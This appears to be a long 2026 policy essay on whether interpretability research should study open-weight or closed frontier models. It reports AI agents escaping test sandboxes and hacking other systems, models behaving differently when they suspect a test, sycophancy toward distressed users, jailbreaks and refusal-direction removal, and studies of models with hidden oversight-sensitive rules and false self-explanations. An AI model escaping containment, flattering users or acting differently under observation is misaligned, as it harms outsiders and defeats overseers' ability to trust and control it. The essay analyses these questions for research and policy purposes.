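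Of the harms discussed here, harm to people who use ChatGPT for comfort is the most likely to have a cause inside the model. These users aren't trying to misuse it, so if it affirms a delusion or goes along with despair, that is the model's own tendency. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too agreeable. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings, and said its usual tests had not caught the problem. OpenAI has also acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken over a long conversation.

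Interpretability researchers could usefully study what a model represents about a user's state of mind, and what changes between the fifth message of a conversation and the five-hundredth. Outside researchers could not study either in GPT-4o because it is closed. Some remedies, such as checking users' ages or alerting a parent, are product decisions that don't require knowing why a model flatters people.

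### Errors in high-stakes use

In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. American forces were selecting targets with the help of Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir. They hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had published no findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

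Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

His answer shows how hard attribution can be even when the model is known. A language model inside a targeting system might translate intercepted messages, summarise files or rank a list of sites. It might also have had nothing to do with this target. To find out, an investigator would need to know what the system sent to the model, what the model returned, and what the officers who approved the strike read and did. The military holds those records. Anthropic has full white-box access to Claude, but that access doesn't provide this information.

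If the records became available and showed that Claude had accurately summarised an outdated file about the site, the fault would lie in the database and in people who trusted the output too much. If they showed that Claude had left out a warning that was in the file, researchers would have something to look for inside the model. Nobody outside the investigation can say whether either happened.

Civilian errors are often just as obscure. A bank or hospital that acts on a model's wrong answer has little reason to disclose the mistake or name the model, and it may never learn that the answer was wrong. Faulty code can also go unnoticed, since months can pass between a model writing it and someone exploiting it. The public record is therefore too incomplete to rank models by this kind of harm.

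### Why counting incidents does not settle it

Developers of closed models can monitor their own services and publish what they see. Developers of open-weight models can't do this once someone downloads the model. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if someone plans a biological attack with a model on their own computer, there is typically no way to know. The post allows for exceptions where a company hosts the open model, as in the LameHug case.

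The resulting bias is easy to underestimate. The number of recorded incidents equals the number that happened, multiplied by the chance that someone notices an incident and the chance that whoever notices it makes it public. An imaginary database has 90 incidents from closed models and 10 from open-weight ones. If developers notice half of the incidents on closed models and publish a fifth of those, one in ten reaches the database, so 900 incidents happened on closed models.

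Suppose people publish half of the open-weight incidents they notice. If they notice 5% of those incidents, the 10 on record represent 400, and closed models caused more harm. If they notice only 1%, the 10 represent 2,000, and open-weight models caused more than twice as much harm as closed ones. All these numbers are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, and which models caused more harm depends on them.

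Every source of evidence has its own blind spot.

| Evidence | Where it starts | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' investigations | Accounts on the developer's own service | Other services and private machines |
| Hotlines and forum monitoring | Material that offenders share | Material that stays on a device or in encrypted chats |
| Incident response | Break-ins that victims discover | The attacker's model, unless it left traces |
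| Lawsuits | People who can identify a company | Harm with no obvious defendant |
| Samples of public posts | The output of one platform | Private use, and every other platform |

Incidents also differ in how much harm they represent, so counting them can overstate the harm done with closed models. Anthropic removed an account that ran about 70 fake news sites and had published at least 8,913 articles, most of which attracted hardly any readers. An incident count gives this operation the same weight as a successful data theft. Developers of closed models catch many operations early because they can watch them being built, so their records include failed operations that would never have come to light if the model had run on a private machine.

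Commercial interest probably plays a part too. A developer that publishes misuse reports looks vigilant, and it can leave out anything embarrassing. In August 2025 Anthropic wrote that its Claude cases "likely reflect consistent patterns of behaviour across all frontier AI models". That is a reasonable guess, but it extrapolates from Anthropic's own customers and doesn't cover the models behind the frontier, which are the ones at issue here.

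### Do commodity models or popular closed products do more harm now?

People who think commodity models cause most present harm usually start by noting that ordinary crime requires little capability. Scammers and makers of fake nudes want a cheap model that produces what they request, and open-weight models stripped of their safety training are free on Hugging Face. One common way to remove that training came from interpretability research. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that refusals in many chat models depend on a single direction in the activations, and that deleting this direction stops most refusals.

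Anthropic's cases partly fit this view. Almost none of the recorded misuse involved the company's strongest models. One researcher spent weeks planning risky experiments on bird flu with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because classifiers blocked the work on better models. Anthropic judged that these weaker models gave limited help. When a closed model refuses their requests, people may turn next to services like the virologists' reseller. As closed developers tighten their safeguards, more misuse is likely to move to models whose use nobody monitors, so recorded misuse could fall even if actual misuse does not.

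But those cases are evidence about cheaper, weaker models, which are not necessarily open-weight. Haiku is a commodity model by most standards, and it is closed. Opus, which also appears throughout the cyber cases, is neither cheap nor weak. Professional spies and extortionists stole customers' keys and bought access through intermediaries to get Claude, which suggests that a free model would not have served them as well.

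The argument for popular closed products is that they have the most users, are easy to access, and take no technical skill to misuse. Grok is the strongest example, because a single feature on a social network put millions of sexualised images in public within days. The chatbot lawsuits also support this argument. However, it relies mostly on harms that are visible by nature. Grok posted its images where anyone could count them, while users of some dark web forums avoid Grok because they don't want their activity to be counted.

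On this evidence, neither claim holds for harm as a whole. Open models look like the main source of child abuse imagery among committed offenders, while closed products look like the main source of harm to ordinary chatbot users. Closed models dominate the published cybercrime cases, but I would put little weight on that because most of those publishing are closed developers. Adding the categories together would require deciding how to weigh a stolen database, a faked nude and a death against each other, and no one has proposed a convincing way to do that.

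For interpretability, the more important distinction is between harms that a user intends and harms that nobody intends. Most recorded harm from open-weight models is intended. The offender wants the output and can often undo a fix to the model, so understanding the model better helps defenders only modestly. The clearest recorded cases of unintended harm, such as a chatbot encouraging someone's despair, come from closed products whose internals outside researchers cannot examine. Open-weight models surely cause unintended harm too, in companion apps and in code they write for American companies, but hardly anyone is in a position to report it.

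## Do the gravest risks begin with models that few people can use yet?

Incident records cover only harms that have already happened. People who want interpretability researchers to study frontier models usually worry more about unprecedented harms, such as an agent that its developer can't stop or an attack that no earlier model could have carried out. Their argument has four premises.

1. New dangerous abilities appear in frontier models first.
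2. Developers use those models internally before the public can.
3. A severe failure needs only one model, however few people use it.
4. Open-weight models gain similar abilities later, so studying the frontier early buys time.

If all four are true, the number of people using a model today is a bad guide to where the worst harm will come from. Most of the evidence comes from computer security, where testers can check whether a break-in worked. Britain's AI Security Institute cautions in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that its results support no conclusions about other abilities, so the pattern could differ in biology, for example.

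### Do dangerous abilities appear at the frontier first?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but gave access only to selected defenders of important software. It was much better than its predecessors at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. Anthropic had earlier asked Claude Opus 4.6, its top model in February, to write exploits for flaws it had found in the Firefox browser. Opus succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview also ran code of its own choosing in 21 cases on ExploitBench, a test built on 41 known flaws. The only other model to do so succeeded in two cases, with the help of proprietary tools.

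Anthropic has an interest in making its models look powerful, but AISI found something similar. It has tested models' cyber abilities since 2023, and the most capable ones have always been closed. It says Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, brought some of the largest jumps it has seen.

Some people think the reaction to Mythos was excessive. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions the objection that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. This is a fair point against treating Mythos as unique, but it does not weaken the premise, because GPT-5.5 is also a closed frontier model.

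A more serious objection is that the model may not be the most important part of an AI system. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without a model like Mythos. The security company Aisle claimed in June that its own AI system was beating Mythos in several tests. Aisle sells that system, so its claim needs checking, but good tools can get more out of a weaker model.

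A dangerous ability can also appear in an existing model when somebody runs it with more computing. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a Lyptus Research study of the longest hacking tasks that models could complete, measured by the time a person would need. Since 2024 that length has doubled every 5.7 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex reached 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. That increase equals about ten months of progress at the recent rate.

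So the first premise is roughly right for models tested under the same conditions. It is less reliable as a prediction of where an ability will first show up in the world.

### Agents that left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The WIRED article *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes the agents as acting autonomously. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies.

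These incidents show that a model can harm outsiders during a test, even when no customer or criminal is using it. Nobody could have identified that risk from usage figures.

These incidents do less to show that the risk is confined to the best closed models. Independent researchers also reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model, had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running software safely. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found Kimi K3 better at building exploits than any open-weight model available in June, but it was not the most capable model overall. To escape, an agent must be able to find a hole in its sandbox and be inclined to use it, so a much weaker agent might escape from a badly built sandbox.

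OpenAI responded mainly by improving the containment. Axios reported on 18 August that the company was pausing some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes the new arrangements. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

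None of those three measures requires anyone to know why a model left its sandbox. That is sensible, since a company shouldn't have to wait for an explanation before it secures its systems. But it also makes these incidents weaker support for interpretability than they first appear. Whether looking inside the models helped explain what happened is a separate question, discussed later.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that Anthropic ran its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and its successor, Mythos 5.2, in 3.1%, so more capable models do not necessarily break out more often. But Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did,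 and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Some of the improvement could come from the model behaving better when it suspects a test.

### How much happens before release

Developers use their models before the public can. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and then to release, so staff use is a standard stage in between. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November that Anthropic will, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. This wait would be pointless if Anthropic's researchers didn't normally use new models before release.

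Nobody outside the companies knows how long this stage usually lasts. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September and to everyone on 13 October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. Those dates don't show how long Google's own staff had already been using it.

The private stage is probably getting longer at Anthropic. In the same essay, Amodei announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It had also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this. The release pause should reduce misuse by customers, but only Anthropic's staff and perhaps a few partners will have access to any new model it finishes in the meantime, so hardly anyone else could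 notice if something went wrong inside that model.

### Is one model enough?

Suppose that each time an agent runs, there is a small chance p that it does something disastrous. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose p, the chance of a disaster on each run, is 1 in 100,000. A developer that runs the agent 10,000 times before release then has a 9.5% chance of a disaster. That risk is intolerable, and it arises before any member of the public has used the model, so the third premise is correct but incomplete.

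But if the developer releases the model and customers run it a million times, the chance rises to 99.995%. Among models that could cause the same disaster, the popular one is much the more dangerous. (The figures are invented, and p is unlikely to be the same in both settings. Testers may push an agent harder than customers do, while customers may supervise it less.)

A frontier model that few people use is therefore the main worry only until widely used models can do the same damage. How long that takes depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

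### How far behind open-weight models are

Several groups have measured the lag. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares an open-weight Chinese model from June with earlier American ones. Mantell and Stewart summarise their Epoch AI colleagues' comparison of cyber abilities, and Epoch AI has a separate estimate for general ability. A forum post called *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

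| Source | What it measured | Open-weight models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| Mantell and Stewart | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| The Decoder | Cyber | Open models in general | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI | Overall ability | The best since January 2026 | 4 on average |
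| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | Open models in general | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | Open models in general | 8 to 10 |

The figures are closer than they seem, because the groups measure the lag from different dates. AISI compares release dates. Epoch's cyber figure appears to measure back from October, when Epoch published the comparison, but Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 (157) and GPT-5.5 (162). OpenAI released those two models 23 and 16 weeks before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so the lag at the announcement was about four to five months. By October the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart add that some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

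The gap between public and private benchmarks is harder to dismiss. A developer can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, and inflate its model's score. If open-weight developers do this more than closed ones, the true lag is closer to the longer estimates. AISI's results may show a similar pattern. On short tasks that each test one skill, GLM-5.2 did as well as models released four months earlier. But on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only matched a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats the simulation result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and it cannot tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan.

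The lag shows no clear trend either. AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones in cyber ability through most of 2025, so they have been catching up by that measure. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the estimated lag in general ability grew slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

A lag of 5.7 months is one doubling at the rate Lyptus measured. GPT-5.3 Codex gained more than one doubling when it was given five times as many tokens. If open-weight models respond the same way, an attacker who spends more could already do with a downloaded model what one who spends less can do with a frontier model. The stall at step 11 gives some reason to doubt that open-weight models do respond this way. They are also cheaper to run. AISI estimates that an attempt at the simulated attack costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19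 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### GLM-5.3 as a test case

GLM-5.3 is the best available example of a dangerous ability spreading from closed models to an open-weight one. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained it to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The company then held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. The first users were selected security partners, so few people could use even this open-weight model during that time.

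Anthropic staff tested GLM-5.3 after its weights were released. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, conclude that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits without human help. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, a post on a web-hosting company's blog, gives the models' scores as 50 working exploits in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the success rates were 12% and 14%, and chance could easily explain the difference. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about five months before Fasano and colleagues published.

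The two models differ much more in their safeguards. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's refusals in simulated attacks, and succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. But critics told them that such protections become harder to enforce once people can download and alter a model. The exact bypass rate hardly matters for a determined attacker, who can often remove the refusals altogether.

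Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of free models, but others without that motive support its main finding. CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, so misuse may not be the only risk.

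Epoch's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports the most realistic test. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and the model used them to work out how to attack the current version of the browser. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each, and never refused. Setting up the experiment cost more than $100,000, which an ordinary criminal would not spend. Similar attempts against Google's Chrome failed after about the same amount was spent. Firefox's developers have since fixed a further flaw that the recent attacks depended on.

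### What the head start is worth

Open-weight models gain abilities similar to those of closed frontier models, usually within about half a year. Whether studying the closed models early gives a useful head start depends on what people do with those months.

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview is the clearest success of early access. The defenders who had access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. They did this with black-box access, without needing to see the model's activations, and nobody has shown a comparable benefit from interpretability.

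Interpretability research is also slower than bug hunting. Suppose an open-weight equivalent arrives five months after a closed model's release. An outside team that spends two months after the release negotiating access and four on its project finishes a month after the equivalent arrives. If the developer's own team gets the model two months before release, it finishes the same project three months before the equivalent arrives. (A real project can easily take a year.) A short lag therefore weakens the case for outsiders to study frontier models much more than the case for the developers' own researchers to do so.

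A team that finishes early still has to get its result to somebody who can use it. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to hack using its own methods, so the model may work differently inside from Mythos Preview.

Cybersecurity is also a favourable case for the argument, because defenders can repair software. Five months' warning would be worth much less if the new ability were helping people make a pathogen, since stockpiling medicines and screening orders for dangerous genetic material take longer than patching a browser.

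AISI also stresses that nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public. This is a good reason to study a dangerous ability before anyone publishes a model that has it, and to study the open-weight model afterwards. A slow project on GLM-5.3 will still be relevant in two years if criminals are still running their copies. Mythos Preview, by contrast, has already been superseded, and Anthropic can switch it off.

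Other critics reject the focus on new abilities. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single difficult task holds back most of the criminal economy. Merely competent agents, run privately, could help with many tasks at once, such as breaking into a network and expanding access across it. On this view, GLM-5.2 crossed the important threshold in June because it was an adequate model that anyone could run unobserved. Less capable models were enough for the scams and fake nudes already on record.

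Blanco reports Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The absence of attributed attacks is mildly reassuring, but a month is not long for criminals to adopt a new tool or for investigators to trace an attack.

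## Who can look inside which models, and which ones do they study?

A head start on a dangerous model only helps people who can look inside it, and few people outside the big laboratories can do that with a new closed model. But there are several levels of access between typing into an app and having a model's weights and training data, and each one allows research that the level below does not.

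| What outsiders get | What they can do with it | Where they can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Test how the model behaves | Claude Fable 5.2 and other closed models |
| Probabilities of likely tokens | Estimate how confident the model is in an answer | Some closed models' paid interfaces |
| Activations | Train probes and sparse autoencoders, and steer the model if the service allows changes | Open-weight models on shared research services |
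| Weights | Do all of the above, retrain the model and keep a fixed copy | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Qwen3.8-27B |
| Weights, training data and code | Trace a habit to the text that taught it | Pythia, OLMo, SmolLM |

Researchers can learn things from a model's word probabilities that its replies don't show. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, by James Michaelov of MIT and nine colleagues, gives the example of a camper who forgets her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. A model with some grasp of the physical world should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water". If it gives "clothes" 60%, "leaves" 0.2% and "water" 0.001%, its reply will probably be "clothes", which doesn't show how it ranks the other two. An interface that lists only the five most likely words may omit both. Researchers therefore need probabilities for words they choose,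 and Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model that has offered those since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, two early language models.

Researchers who can only read a model's activations can train a probe. With the weights, they can also plant a fault in the model and check whether a method finds it, or calculate how much a small change in each activation would alter the answer.

Checkpoints, the copies of a model that its developer saved during training, also help researchers trace a behavior back through training. Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM come with checkpoints, data and code, but they are much less capable than Kimi K3.1 Pro. The models that researchers can study most completely are therefore poor examples of frontier models.

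### Why closed models make poor research subjects

Michaelov and colleagues identify three problems. The first, which they call the versioning problem, is that a developer can change a closed model without telling anyone, or withdraw it. When researchers tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers, scores changed by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the test on them. A researcher who has downloaded an open-weight model can run the same version for years.

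The credit assignment problem arises because a closed product may combine a language model with hidden instructions, filters, web search and a memory of earlier chats. If Claude refuses a request, an outsider can't always tell whether the refusal came from the model or a separate filter. A researcher would need to know this before trying to explain the refusal from the model's activations.

Developers withhold information that researchers need, a problem called information restriction. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model whose internal states are publicly available.

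They conclude that mechanistic interpretability, which studies those internal states, is impossible on closed models. It is only sometimes possible on open-weight models, because some questions also require the training data or code. Researchers could in principle use a closed model's behaviour to infer how it works, but only if its developer first fixed all three problems.

The paper defines a closed model as one that takes in text and gives back text, and its conclusion about closed models follows almost directly from that definition. The conclusion is correct for ordinary customers, but it doesn't apply to the developer's own staff or to outsiders the developer gives access to.

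The paper also accepts closed models as subjects for research on harm, since a single example can establish that a harmful behaviour exists.

### How much does looking inside add?

Access to activations is only worth negotiating for if it reveals something that questioning the model does not. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pando* on 720 small models. They trained each model to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as answering "yes" only when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. They also trained some models to explain their rule truthfully and others to explain it falsely, and gave the rest no training in explaining it.

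An AI agent then saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. In some trials it also saw the model's explanation or the output of one interpretability tool. When the models explained themselves truthfully, their explanations helped the agent at least as much as any tool. When the explanations were false or missing, gradient-based tools, which measure how strongly each part of the input affects the answer, raised the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

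Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let D be the decisions the agent has seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. The most that W can add to the best achievable accuracy is

√(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The term I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much someone who already knows D, V and X learns about Y from W. If they learn nothing new, the gain is zero. A gain of 5 percentage points requires I to be at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 in natural units, or about 0.007 bits. This tiny amount of information has to concern the decision itself, and the agent must not be able to get it by asking.

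These were small models with simple rules, so the tools might do better on other models. But such rules should have been easy to find, and several well-known tools still didn't help. Anyone who pays for white-box access should compare its results with what they could have found by questioning the model well.

### Outsiders inside closed companies

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the British evaluator Apollo Research, argues that such tests could not have caught incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. However, OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints of GPT-5. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, an American nonprofit, developers gave METR access to their most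 capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. Each developer approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

Anthropic went further in October, announcing "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require them to redact sensitive details. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

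METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to disclose that evidence had been redacted, but readers cannot check the reasoning behind its conclusion.

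Redaction would harm interpretability research even more. A policymaker can use an estimate of how fast models are improving without seeing the data behind it, but other researchers can't test a claim that a certain circuit makes a model deceptive unless they can see the circuit. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of the METR arrangement that repeatable tests matter alongside access.

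It is unclear whether METR's team can read Claude's activations. Employee-like access could include activations, since some Anthropic employees study them. But METR could estimate the pace of research without them.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations with narrower assignments.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. The team will have access to a selection of released and unreleased models, along with checkpoints and training data. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using transcripts, monitoring records and text sampled from checkpoints.

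Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff can use a handful of models and read their unedited reasoning, but that this is "not comparable" to employee-like access. OpenAI must approve each of these staff members and any request for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

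Goodfire, an interpretability company, is the only one of the four whose stated assignment includes looking inside the models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that Goodfire will analyse "model internals" to help monitor and debug training. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. A contractor can do excellent research but has less reason than an independent evaluator to publish something that embarrasses its client.

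| Who looks inside | Activations? | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Unclear | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot block a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Unclear, though access includes checkpoints | OpenAI can request redactions, including of evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Unclear | As for METR, and nothing about internal-only models |
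| Goodfire at OpenAI | Yes | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions weaken its conclusions. But Apollo can publish something it learned from talking to OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

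The restriction on Transluce is the most serious for anyone worried about models that the public cannot use. Its staff will study at least one such model but may not publish results about it. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The programme is still in its first pilots, and Transluce and OpenAI plan a deeper assessment in early 2027. For now, the only outsiders who clearly can study the internals of OpenAI's models are those who work mainly for OpenAI.

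### What governments can demand

Government institutes also test closed models before release. In December 2026, Britain's AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which includes tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. AISI presumably counted these cases by reading the model's written reasoning rather than its activations. It is unclear whether AISI or its American counterpart, CAISI, can read the activations of closed models.

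The US government's access to top models became more formal in 2026 but no more transparent. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could use these models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether testers get anything beyond the text the models produce, or what they are allowed to publish.

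The European Commission has the clearest legal powers, and it doesn't need a developer's consent to use them. The Next Web reported in August that the Commission could now evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission request access through paid interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and appoint independent experts to do the evaluations.

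The article does not mention activations, but "further appropriate technical means" looks broad enough to cover them. A developer might dispute that reading, or argue that the Commission could answer its question with less access. The Act also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, so other researchers might never see the findings of an inspection.

It is also uncertain how far these powers apply to unreleased models. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue a research exemption puts the testing of such models outside the law. If they are right, the Commission would have little power over the cases it reportedly plans to investigate, in which agents escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments.

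### What published weights don't solve

Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but hardly anyone can run it at home. Its weights take up 2.8 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of twenty Nvidia H200 processors, which hold 141 gigabytes each. Compressing the weights by half would halve the number of processors. Running the model and recording what happens inside it takes more memory still.

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes gathering data to train a sparse autoencoder on one layer of an earlier Moonshot model, the trillion-weight Kimi K2 Thinking. Tens of millions of tokens can be enough for a small model, but Goodfire collected activations for 3 billion, roughly half the length of English Wikipedia. The activations took up about 33 terabytes after compression.

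At 100 tokens a second, the job would have taken 347 days. Goodfire instead modified software that companies use to serve models to customers, and reached 14,000 tokens a second on a machine with eight graphics processors. Ten such machines could finish the job in about six hours.

That comes to 480 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour, the bill is $1,440, which many university groups could afford. The engineering probably cost more. To run quickly, serving software mixes text from many documents and cuts long documents into pieces, so Goodfire had to write code that matched every activation to the right word. The calculation also leaves out failed attempts, storage and training the sparse autoencoder, and it covers only one of the model's 61 layers. Activations for all 61 would take up about 2,000 terabytes.

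Mixture-of-experts models pose an added difficulty because each of their sub-networks, known as experts, processes only part of the text. In most layers of Kimi K2 Thinking, a small component called a router chooses 8 of 384 experts for each token, so the average expert handles about 2% of tokens. A researcher who wants a million examples of one expert processing a token needs about 48 million tokens of text, and more if the router seldom chooses that expert.

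The router also complicates experiments. When deleting a feature changes the model's answer, the feature may have contributed to the answer directly, or its removal may have made the router send later text to different experts. To separate these effects, researchers have to record the router's choices or hold them fixed.

Goodfire read the running total to which each layer adds its output, so it didn't have to deal with individual experts. That was enough to find features and steer the model's reasoning while it worked on a problem. But the running total does not show which experts produced a feature, so it would be of limited help for tracing a full circuit.

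Shared research services remove much of the computing burden. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and its European counterpart, eDIF, run widely used open-weight models and let researchers study the models' internal states for free. Researchers use a tool called NNsight to write a short program specifying which activations to read or change, and the service runs it on its own machines. However, they can study only the models that the service hosts.

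These services also show that people can study activations without holding the weights. Anthropic or OpenAI could in principle offer something similar for a closed model. They would have reasons to refuse, because the activations might help a competitor copy the model or an attacker learn to evade probes. A developer could reduce those risks by admitting only approved researchers and limiting how much they can record. That would still give access to far more people than a team of six in the developer's offices.

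### Which models researchers study

A count of the models used in recent interpretability papers would be the best evidence of which models the field studies. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 200 papers but organises them by method, not by model. The available evidence therefore comes from individual projects, which may not be typical.

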